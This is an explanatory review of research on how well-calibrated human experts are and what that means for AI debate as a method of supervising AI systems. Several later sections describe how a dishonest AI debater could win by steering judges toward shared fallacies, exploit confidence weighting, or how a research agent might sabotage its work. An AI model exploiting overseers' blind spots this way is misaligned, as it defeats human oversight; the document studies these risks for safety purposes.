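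Klein had studied firefighters with excellent intuitions, and Kahneman had studied people's mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably shows some sign that it is about to collapse, but there is probably no such public sign of a stock's future price, because the current price would already reflect it.

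These two theories are about accuracy. We can use them to identify who is likely to have good resolution, but good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration. The Canadian analysts were very skilled but underconfident, and someone who says 50% about every stock can be perfectly calibrated without any skill. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) supports the emphasis on the environment, but also only for accuracy, which differed much more between tasks than between forecasters in its study of temperature and precipitation forecasts.

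Most of what Kahneman and Klein write about confidence is discouraging. They argue that people feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if that evidence is weak, so several flimsy items that repeat one another can produce more confidence than they justify. Kahneman experienced this himself as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt sure that he understood each new candidate. This is only one person's recollection, but it is an example of statistical feedback failing to reduce confidence.

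They also point out that a professional may be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. A financial analyst might judge a company's prospects well but have no idea whether its stock is underpriced. An analyst who gets plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term questions and very little on long-term ones may become too confident about the long term.

### Kind and wicked environments

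*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the situation in which a person learns something with the one in which they use it. An environment is kind if the information in the two situations matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically.

Their main example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose employees. The manager never finds out how people with low scores would have performed, because the company didn't hire them. If the company gives its new employees excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is. If the local university lowers its standards, the manager's experience with earlier graduates will be a poor guide to later ones. Similar problems came up earlier with the doctor who X-rays only some patients, the intensive care physicians whose predictions can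 affect treatment, and the seasonal forecasters who relied on the climate of 1961 to 1990.

Experience can strengthen a wrong belief. In the early twentieth century, a New York doctor was famous for feeling patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid fever. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease between patients on his hands.

This theory is also mainly about accurate inference, but it comes closer to explaining calibration. In a kind environment, the frequencies a person has seen are roughly the frequencies they will meet, so they have the information they need to be calibrated even if chance makes each case hard to predict. In an earlier experiment, Hogarth and Soyer let participants watch a simulated process produce one outcome after another. The participants then gave quite accurate probabilities for problems that most people get wrong.

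However, Hogarth and colleagues treat a kind environment as necessary but not sufficient for accurate judgment. They attribute errors made in a kind environment to the person. Their theory is therefore consistent with Keren's results for both the expert and the amateur bridge players, but it doesn't explain why the two groups differed.

Wright and colleagues expect poor probability judgments when people have little relevant data or outcome feedback to learn from (they call this low "learnability"), when people don't know enough about the subject or about probability, or when a researcher asks for the answer in an unsuitable form. In one study, for example, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they stated probabilities than when they stated odds. Weather forecasters have none of these problems. They have plenty of data, detailed feedback and practice in using the scale. These advantages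 can easily explain their success, but because forecasters have all of them at once, we can learn almost nothing from their case about which one matters most.

### Judging the case and neglecting the class

A rival explanation doesn't depend on differences in feedback. Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002), in *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, examined how well research on mental shortcuts could account for the probabilities experts give in their work. They and their collaborators argue that people judge a claim mainly by how strongly the evidence in the particular case supports it, and give too little weight to how often such claims are true and how well that kind of evidence predicts the truth.

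We can work out the consequences with the standard rule for updating probabilities:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose a piece of evidence is four times as likely if a claim is true than if it is false. If half of such claims are true, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If only 10% are true, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, or 31%. If 80% are true, the odds start at 4 to 1 and rise to 16 to 1, or 94%.

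Suppose someone learned to judge such evidence where the base rate was 50% and gives the same answers at every base rate. The table also shows the results for evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

| Evidence | What the person says | Correct at a 10% base rate | Correct at a 50% base rate | Correct at an 80% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the claim | 80% | 31% | 80% | 94% |
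| Counts against the claim | 20% | 3% | 20% | 50% |

When this person says 80%, they are calibrated at a base rate of 50%, overconfident at 10% and underconfident at 80%. This could happen even if they received the same feedback at all three base rates, or none. The lower row shows that at a 10% base rate they also say 20% when the right answer is 3%, so the problem is more than overconfidence. All of their probabilities there are too high, much like those of the doctors who overestimated disease.

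The quality of the evidence affects calibration in a similar way. Suppose the base rate is 50% and a person says 80% whenever the evidence looks fairly convincing. If such evidence is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, they should say 60%, so they are overconfident. In a field where it is 19 times as likely, they are underconfident, because they should say 95%.

Brenner, Griffin and Koehler (2005) developed a mathematical version in *Modeling patterns of probability calibration with random support theory*. In their model, calibrated people raise or lower all their probabilities to match the base rate, and spread them out more widely when the evidence is better. People who focus on the individual case do too little of both. According to Åstebro and Koehler (2007), laboratory studies that varied the base rate and the quality of the evidence produced the expected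 errors.

### A test with inventions

Åstebro and Koehler's study, *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process*, applied the theory to a Canadian program that advises inventors. An expert rated each invention on 37 points, such as its likely profitability, and then discussed it with colleagues before the group agreed on a grade. The process took five to seven hours. The researchers later found out which of 559 inventions had gone on sale.

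| Grade | Inventions | Share that went on sale |
|---|---|---|
| A (recommended) | 28 | 71% |
| B (may go forward, but needs more data) | 38 | 24% |
| C (may go forward, modest returns likely) | 82 | 20% |
| D (doubtful) | 341 | 4% |
| E (stop) | 70 | 1% |

The experts were good at ranking inventions. But only 11% of the inventions went on sale, and 103 of the 148 graded A, B or C did not. The probabilities that Åstebro and Koehler derived from the experts' judgments were too high and too extreme, as the theory predicts for a field with a low base rate and weak evidence. The experts were more cautious about inventions with especially uncertain prospects, though not cautious enough.

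This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the experts never stated any probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler built a statistical model that estimated each invention's chance of getting an A, B or C, and treated this as the expert's probability that it would go on sale. But an expert could reasonably give a C to an invention they thought would probably fail. Before the program had figures on outcomes, its senior analyst said the program expected "less than 10%" of inventions to be commercially successful. That is close to the 11% that went on sale, though an invention can go on sale without being commercially successful. So the experts may have known the base rate quite well.

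They also had very little feedback. Inventions took about a year and a half to reach the market, and the program's staff learned about them mainly from newspaper articles they happened to find. Even if the experts were badly calibrated, we couldn't tell whether the cause was too little feedback or neglect of the base rate.

### How well the rival fits the other groups

The seasonal weather forecasters provide a better comparison, because the same people forecast both temperature and precipitation and waited equally long for the results. They were underconfident about warm seasons and overconfident about precipitation, which a difference in feedback can't explain. We would expect this pattern if temperature was easier to predict and they didn't adjust enough for the difference in difficulty.

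Several other groups fit too:

- The physicians who overestimated streptococcal infections faced a low base rate, as did the investigators who overestimated their clinical trials' chances of closing on time.
- The primary care practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey treated a positive stress test as much stronger evidence than it is.
- The Canadian analysts had a base rate near 50% and could evidently predict events very well, so the theory predicts underconfidence without any appeal to accountability.
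- The confidence of the American nuclear estimates hardly changed between 1957 and 1966, while their accuracy rose enormously.

The cancer specialists were asked about a group of similar patients, which directed their attention to the base rate, information that people supposedly neglect.

Other results go against the theory. About 60% of the Warsaw bridge contracts succeeded, so people who neglected the base rate should have given probabilities that were a little too low on average, but the amateurs' were too high. Tornadoes are rare, so the theory predicts probabilities that are too high, but those in the Storm Prediction Center's daily outlooks were too low. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident about harder forecasts, although the theory predicts they would be less so. And the National Weather Service's rain forecasts were more cautious for days further ahead, by about the right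 amount, which requires an adjustment that the theory predicts people will make badly.

The doctors' errors also don't all come from neglecting the base rate. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead concluded that their physicians used it correctly. Morgan and colleagues' practitioners gave estimates that were far too high even before they saw a test result, so they seem to have misjudged the base rate itself.

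On balance, the theory fits more of these groups than feedback alone does. But the two explanations overlap, because outcomes are one way to learn how common something is and how far to trust the evidence for it. A rain forecaster can learn this from years of rainy and dry days, or from a computer that has already counted them. If this information is what matters, people without outcome feedback might do just as well once given the right frequencies. The interviews about *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, in which one presentation removed most of the error, are some evidence for this.

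### Trick questions and random errors

In the early 1990s, Gigerenzer, Juslin and others argued that much of the overconfidence found in studies arose because researchers chose misleading questions. Suppose someone assumes that the country they have heard more about has more people, and this works for 80% of all pairs of countries. They are right to be 80% confident in their answers. But if a researcher picks many pairs like Finland and Zambia (Zambia has more people), the rule might work only 60% of the time, and the person will look overconfident by 20 percentage points.

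Critics replied that randomly chosen questions reduce overconfidence only because they are easier. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed the evidence in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* and found that difficulty didn't account for the whole difference in overconfidence between random and selected questions. The hard-easy effect also almost disappeared when they corrected for two statistical problems.

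One problem is that the ends of the scale limit which errors can show up. If people choose between two answers and state a confidence from 50% to 100%, someone who is right half the time cannot look underconfident, and someone who is always right cannot look overconfident. Any carelessness in using the scale will then produce a hard-easy effect, with overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

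Luck can also make people look miscalibrated. If several people are all 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run, those who happen to get 80% right on one test will look underconfident by five points, and those who get 70% right will look overconfident by five. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff guarded against some of this by giving their hard and easy tests to new people, but that doesn't remove the effect of the scale.

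*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed how random error can make the same judgments look both overconfident and underconfident. Suppose 100 claims each have a 90% chance of being true and another 100 each have a 10% chance. A person knows which claims are which, but a fifth of the time writes 10% instead of 90%, or the reverse.

For the claims with a 90% chance of being true, the person's average answer is 74%, so they seem underconfident. But a researcher who draws a calibration curve groups the claims by answer. The person answered "90%" for 80 of the likely claims, of which 72 are true, and for 20 of the unlikely ones, of which two are true. Only 74 of these 100 claims are true, so the person now seems overconfident.

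The argument provoked a reply in the same journal, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000). Whether the cause is careless slips or a consistent bias, someone relying on this person's answers will find that only 74% of the claims rated at 90% are true. The cause does affect the remedy, because asking the person twice and averaging the answers would help with careless slips but not with a consistent bias.

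These objections apply mainly to laboratory quizzes, and perhaps to part of the overconfidence in Friedman's surveys. They can't explain the largest errors among working experts. The physicians who estimated a 62% chance of streptococcal infection were judging ordinary patients rather than trick questions. Random error could hardly raise an average from 8% to 62%, and it can't explain why nearly all the finance executives gave ranges narrower than the historical record.

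### Knowledge without feedback

Experts usually have both more knowledge and more feedback than other people, so we also have to look at the effect of knowledge by itself. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that training people in an unfamiliar task improved both their accuracy and their calibration. But calibration improved with knowledge only until people got about 80% of the answers right, and people who did better than that tended to be underconfident. The early reviews also noted that expertise made no difference to calibration when questions were equally difficult.

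Knowledge can improve calibration by making people right more often. Suppose someone is 75% confident on average and gets 60% of the answers right. If they study until they get 75% right and their confidence stays the same, their overconfidence disappears, although they have learned nothing about the limits of their knowledge. If their accuracy keeps rising and their confidence still doesn't change, they become underconfident.

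A more recent study of real experts gave similar results. Han and Dunning, in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident, but their resolution was about as low as the non-experts', and they were at least as confident in their wrong answers. According to the John Templeton Foundation's account of the study, the experts' higher number of correct answers could explain their lower overconfidence.

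The same could be true of Keren's bridge experts, whose better calibration might come more from knowing the game than from anything they learned about their own confidence.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out how much feedback matters, researchers would have to vary it separately from the base rate, the quality of the evidence and people's knowledge. Medical records would be suitable, if later tests had established the right diagnosis for every patient, including those whom doctors originally considered healthy. The experiment could work like this:

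1. Researchers test practicing doctors' knowledge of a disease, then randomly assign them to groups.
2. They draw patients with and without the disease at random from the records, in proportions that give base rates of 10%, 50% and 80%. This changes the base rate without changing what each symptom means. Some doctors see detailed records, and others see only a few weak clues.
3. One group gets no help. Another learns the base rate and how reliable the clues are, but never learns any patient's diagnosis. A third learns the diagnosis after each case, and a fourth also gets a regular summary of its calibration.
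4. Every doctor judges some cases twice, so that researchers can measure random error.
5. All the doctors then judge new patients without feedback. For half of them, the base rate changes, and the researchers tell only some of these doctors about it.

If Koehler and colleagues are right, the doctors who get no help will give probabilities that are too high when the disease is rare and too low when it is common. The doctors who learn the frequencies directly will do as well as those who see the diagnoses if frequencies are all that people need, and worse if seeing outcomes has some further benefit. If calibration depends only on how often people are right, groups with equal accuracy will be equally well calibrated whatever feedback they get. The final stage would show whether people had learned to judge the evidence or only to give lower numbers.

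The researchers should give different patients to different doctors so that forecasts don't share outcomes, as many did in the bridge and stock market studies. With 400 independent cases at a stated probability of 80%, the standard error of the share that turned out true would be about two percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the errors in the worked example.

Even this experiment would last only days or weeks, not a whole career, and it couldn't show whether well-calibrated people are more likely to become weather forecasters or bridge experts. To find out, researchers would have to test new recruits before their first forecast and again years later, including those who had left.

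## What debate theory assumes about human judges

The main mathematical models of AI debate assume that a human judge usually gives the right answer to a small question, such as whether one step of an argument is correct. The judge never states a probability, and where the models use probabilities for subclaims, an AI system supplies them. Calibration still matters, because a dishonest debater can win by finding points on which the judge is confidently wrong. However, experiments have mostly measured people's confidence in answers to whole questions, rather than the reliability on small claims that the theory requires.

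### The judge as a function

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute represent the judge as a function, H, from questions to probability distributions over answers:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. If someone asks whether a piece of software sorts a list correctly, H might assign a 90% probability to "yes" and 10% to "no". These probabilities describe how the person's answers would vary if we could ask the question many times afresh. They can differ from how sure the person feels, since someone might say "yes" nine times out of ten and feel certain every time.

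Debaters break claims into subclaims, forming a tree of arguments. An exhaustive check would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a person to judge the claim at the end of every branch. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats this check as the standard that a debate should match. The check would take far too much work, so the debaters follow one branch and a person judges only the claim at its end. Even a perfect debate would therefore reproduce any mistakes that people would make in the exhaustive check.

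The Institute's researchers assume that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. If ε is 0.01, the judge may be wrong about up to 100 of every 10,000 questions.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI research agent that might sabotage its own work. They assume that an AI model imitating human judges decides the debates during training. The agent's developers would have to show that the human judges' systematic error is small and that the imitation adds little more. A model that perfectly imitated an overconfident judge would meet only the second condition.

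Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence about how well people judge, but Buhl and colleagues list several reasons why this might not be enough. People may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check, they may have unnoticed biases, and nobody knows how small the error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

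### Random and systematic errors

Adding judges to a panel corrects random errors but makes a systematic error almost certain. If each judge has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and the judges make their mistakes independently, the majority of a panel of 25 will be right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading argument appeals to most people, so that each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

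Training has a similar effect. Over many debates, an AI debater learns to do whatever earns the most reward on average. If judges pick the wrong winner at random in 20% of debates, honest debaters still win 80% of the time, so honesty still earns more reward. The errors slow learning but don't change what the debater learns. But if judges are wrong whenever an argument contains a particular statistical fallacy, a debater can win by using that fallacy, and further training will make it do so more often.

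For this reason, Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. To be cautious, they also assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, so their argument covers only settings in which an AI system would have to take many bad actions to cause a disaster.

Overconfidence is a systematic error when most people share it. For example, nearly all the finance executives gave ranges that were too narrow, so averaging the widths of thousands of their ranges would still have produced one that was too narrow.

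### Who states the probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have one of the AI debaters state probabilities. Their method addresses a weakness of earlier forms of debate. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding its factors could take impractically long. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and makes ten subclaims, each saying that one range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one subclaim is false, but neither can tell which, so an honest opponent who has to pick out a false one will usually fail.

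In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to say how likely each subclaim is:

1. The first debater, called the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The second, called the estimator, states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator states probabilities for them. In the example, it might give each of the ten a probability of 90%.
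3. The prover picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover then breaks that subclaim down in turn. If the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its earlier one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains. If they conflict in the other direction, it loses.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges whether the last remaining claim is true. If the estimator had said 70% and the person says "true", a prover who called 70% too low gains 0.3, and one who called it too high loses 0.3.

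Human judgment therefore enters only in the last round, as a yes or no. The estimator, rather than the human, needs something like good calibration. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with limited extra computation, an estimator can produce probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. The prover then can't reliably find subclaims for which the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

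The proof assumes that the person's verdicts are correct. If they aren't, the reward trains the estimator to predict the verdicts rather than the truth. Suppose people judge 90% of claims of a certain kind to be true, but only 75% are. An estimator that outputs 75% will lose 0.15 on average to a prover that challenges this as too low, so it will learn to output 90%, reproducing the judges' systematic error.

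### Arguments that survive small errors

The method also needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend too delicately on any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong

This has to hold however the errors are related to one another. A small ρ means a robust argument.

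One of their examples is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose eight of 12 studies favor the drug. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. In the worst case, errors always occur in two favorable studies at once, chosen at random. Each favorable study is then wrong a quarter of the time, but the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority disappears at most 20% of the time. A proof with 12 essential steps is much more fragile because one wrong step invalidates it. Its ρ is 12, so a 5% chance of error at each step could invalidate the proof up to 60% of the time.

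Without stability, a dishonest estimator could state a badly wrong probability for a claim and then hide the error by shifting the probability of each subclaim too slightly to incur much of a penalty. An honest prover with a correct but fragile argument might then lose. A dishonest prover does not benefit from fragile arguments, though, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method requires stability to be useful but not to be safe. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The 2026 version corrects this by using the overall probability of error for each subclaim.

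Training also takes more debates when arguments are fragile. The number needed before the debaters get a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, this factor is 64 if ρ is 4 and 1,728 if ρ is 12. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

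### How overconfidence adds up

Calibration matters more directly if a judge states a probability for each subclaim and someone combines the numbers. Suppose the judge assigns 95% to every subclaim, but only 88% of such subclaims are true. The table assumes that the subclaims are independent.

| What the conclusion needs | Probability according to the judge | How often it holds |
|---|---|---|
| One subclaim | 95% | 88% |
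| All of five subclaims | 77% | 53% |
| All of ten subclaims | 60% | 28% |
| At least three of five subclaims | 99.9% | 98.6% |

If a judge is 95% confident in each subclaim but the subclaims are true only 88% of the time, the error on one subclaim is seven percentage points. It grows to 32 points when the conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, but shrinks to about one point when it needs only a majority of five. Needing only a majority helps much less if the errors have a common cause. If one misconception determines whether all five subclaims are true or false together, the conclusion holds only 88% of the time, the same as for a single subclaim.

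### Ordinary questions and debaters' questions

The assumption that a judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions needs to specify which questions it covers. The Institute's researchers distinguish the natural distribution, the mix of questions people ordinarily encounter, from the induced distribution, the mix that trained debaters present to the judge. The two distributions could be very different.

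Suppose people are wrong about only one ordinary question in 1,000, and all their mistakes involve the same statistical fallacy. If dishonest debaters discover this and steer half of all debates towards the fallacy, the judges could be wrong in that many debates, even though their error rate on ordinary questions would still be one in 1,000.

Good calibration can disappear in the same way. Suppose a judge assigns 90% probability to 1,000 ordinary claims, and 900 are true. A debater that can identify the 100 false ones has a reason to build arguments on them. If it uses all 100, along with 100 of the true claims, only half of the claims the judge now rates at 90% are true, even though the judge evaluates claims the same way as before.

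Gigerenzer and Juslin's argument that researchers had picked misleading questions gives little reason to expect debate judges to be well calibrated, because training may reward debaters for finding such questions. An honest opponent should be able to expose some of the misleading claims before the judge decides, but experiments are needed to find out how many.

Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording which questions trained debaters put to the judge. To calculate how often the judge is wrong, they also need the right answers, and nobody has these for many questions. Teams of experts with plenty of time could supply better answers to some of those questions.

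One proposal would let debate tolerate a judge's errors without identifying which answers are wrong. The debater who opposes a claim may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions, so the claim wins only if its argument would still hold with that many mistakes, wherever they occurred. But the questions relevant to any one debate may make up much less than ε of all questions. The opponent could then overwrite every relevant answer and defeat even a sound argument.

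It is also unclear how to choose ε. One suggestion is to raise it until debate stops producing useful answers, then lower it slightly. This would show how much error the method can tolerate, but not how much error people make. Buhl and colleagues mention the related idea of letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

### Judges with scores and feedback

An early experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested judges under unusually good conditions. Its 19 participants, most of them members of a university debating team, took turns debating and judging difficult questions about science fiction stories. The two debaters had read the story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story.

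Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. They were right in 74% of 96 consultancy sessions, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no clear advantage, with judges right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancy.

The typical gap between the judges' final confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points after debates and 17 after consultancy. In debates, judges tended to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, the figure used in the table above.

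The judges stated a probability each round, learned the right answer as soon as the debate ended, and could see their average score on a leaderboard. The score for a debate was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they asked for. Before this deduction, a judge who said 50% got −1, and one who said 95% got −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong.

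The average score after human debates was −0.89, or roughly −0.8 without the deductions. A judge with the same 84% accuracy who always stated 84% confidence would have scored −0.63. So the judges lowered their average score by varying their confidence from answer to answer, probably because they lost so many points on a few confident mistakes.

Scores and prompt feedback were therefore not enough to prevent confident mistakes. But this was a weak test of whether judges can learn from feedback, because the participants judged 413 sessions, or about 22 each if they shared the work equally, and the experiment had no group without feedback. Michael and colleagues also note that such feedback won't necessarily be available when people use debate to supervise AI systems.

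Some of the judges' mistakes look avoidable. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% they ended the debate after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction debates had no reason to favor either answer, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited people with strong views. Of their 68 American judges, half held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half were skeptical. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease after three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o, or after consultancy with one.

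| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Right before hearing the AI | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right afterward | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.335 |

Debate helped judges most when they were already right. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Skeptical judges were less than five points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the difference could have been due to chance. The conference version of the paper by Rahman and colleagues adds claims about climate change and reports that judges were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate across the two topics.

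Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Their Brier score of 0.231 was only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Someone who was right 70% of the time and always said 70% would have scored 0.21, so judges would again have done better by stating the same confidence every time. However, Rahman and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and some judges reported less than 40% confidence in an answer they had chosen from two options. That makes no sense as a probability, so the score may exaggerate how badly calibrated they were.

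Judges can also go wrong because they trust the AI system they are checking. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants stated a probability, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

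The participants' final answers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. They could have reached 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many seem to have taken not finding contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, who became more confident in a wrong answer, had seen "no reasoning that pointed to Option B". A doctor who assumes a diagnosis was correct because the patient never got back in touch makes the same kind of mistake.

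That experiment included no debate, but *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, describes a preliminary study that came closer to one. Its 192 participants each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, and half first read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right slightly more often (73% compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance) and did clearly better when the AI's own answer was wrong. But their Brier scores were about 14% worse.

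Hearing both sides may improve people's answers without improving the probabilities they assign to them. This conflicts with the better Brier scores that Rahman and colleagues found after debate, perhaps because the two written arguments didn't respond to each other and nobody could question the debaters. Recchia and colleagues caution that their disappointing results apply only to the simple methods they tested. The more encouraging finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is about correcting answers, not knowing how sure to be of them.

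### Confidence in single subclaims

The experiments by Michael, Rahman, Recchia and their colleagues all measured judges' confidence in the answer to a whole question, not their calibration on the individual subclaims of an argument. A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, for example by rejecting a flawed argument because of a step that was correct. In a debate that ends with a single subclaim, the same misunderstanding could decide the result.

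In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note that research on supervising AI has paid much less attention to whether judges find the real flaw than to whether they reach the right verdict. They assembled questions with worked solutions that experts had checked. In some of the question sets, the experts labeled individual sentences as correct or flawed, including about 2,300 sentences on surgery, 1,200 on Lojban and 500 on law. So far Recchia and colleagues have used the material to test AI models.

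Researchers could test people on the same sentences by holding a debate about each one, asking the judge for the probability that it is correct, and using the experts' labels to draw a calibration curve. This test would be easier than the situation that worries theorists, because the sentences come from ordinary AI-written solutions and not from debaters who had learned which claims mislead a judge.

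## Choosing judges for subclaims with no track record

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a new method can detect deception in AI models, and the answer depends on the subclaim that a test on a small model is good evidence about a much larger one. A person has to estimate how likely this subclaim is to be true. Two possible judges are a meteorologist with an excellent record of forecasting rain and a machine learning researcher whose stated probabilities nobody has ever scored. The meteorologist's record covers only weather, which is very different from this subclaim. The researcher understands the subject but may be badly overconfident.

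### The search for superjudges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested looking for "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project. They hoped researchers could find, train or assemble judges who would make honesty the winning strategy for debaters. They suspected that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability. A judge who adjusts when someone points out a bias would push debaters towards honesty, while a judge who likes having their biases confirmed would teach debaters to exploit those biases. Irving and Askell said the threshold was only an intuition, and that it was unclear whether people were above it.

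Choosing judges for debate raises the questions of whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, whether someone who judges well in one subject also judges well in others, and whether training helps. To identify good judges, researchers might compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of known experts. Ideally the comparison wouldn't require the right answers, because debate is meant to settle questions whose answers nobody has. But researchers would still need right answers at first, to find out whether the comparison works. For instance, agreement with other judges would be a poor test if most people fell for the same fallacy, because it would reject the people who didn't.

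Irving and Askell also distinguished knowing a subject from judging arguments about it. Expertise often fails to carry over to other subjects, but they hoped, though they had not shown, that the ability to evaluate arguments might. If it does, a good judge of arguments about biology could also be trusted with arguments about computer science.

In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute asks whether developers could weight individual answers as well as individual judges, giving less weight to answers a judge feels unsure about. Weighting answers this way requires no track record, unlike weighting judges by their calibration.

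Some evidence supports choosing judges by their confidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people and found that judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable. A weighted vote among several judges raised human accuracy from 46% to 65%, the best result of any group method in the study. But each person judged only one debate, so we can't tell whether confident people are better judges or whether people are more reliable when they feel confident.

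Confidence weighting could also help a dishonest debater, who would only need to make one judge very confident. Suppose two judges correctly doubt a subclaim, giving it a 40% chance of being true, while a third falls for a fallacy and gives it 95%. A simple majority would reject the subclaim, but averaging the three probabilities gives 58%, which would accept it.

### Credentials and reputation

The easiest way to choose judges is to pick respected experts. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride et al., 2011) tested this approach in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do, answered five to ten factual questions about their field, discussed their answers, and then privately answered again.

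The experts agreed closely about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even though in some workshops most people were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. Colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. None of the correlations between the two was statistically significant, before or after the discussion.

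Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, however, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. In five of the six workshops, better-regarded experts were at least slightly more accurate after the discussion. Combining all six gives a correlation of about 0.2, which could be due to chance and would explain only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Credentials may therefore be slightly useful, but much less so than the experts believed.

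Burgman and colleagues scored the experts' best guesses but not their calibration, so the study doesn't show whether respected experts are well calibrated. They concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people was to test them. Only one of the 124 attendees refused to share their estimates, so experts may be more willing to take such tests than organizers fear.

Discussion helped in all six workshops. Afterward, the group's average answer was usually at least as good as its most respected member's. Debate judges might not benefit in the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used both people and AI models as judges, discussion in panels of similar judges tended to favor the wrong answer. Judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. The pattern reversed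 in diverse panels.

### Records from other subjects

A good forecasting record is better evidence of calibration than a job title, because it consists of scored probabilities. But superforecasters, who had succeeded at forecasting world politics, badly underestimated progress in AI. General-knowledge questions also seem to be a poor test of experts. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) cites a 1988 study in which experts' performance on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, didn't predict their performance on questions in their own field.

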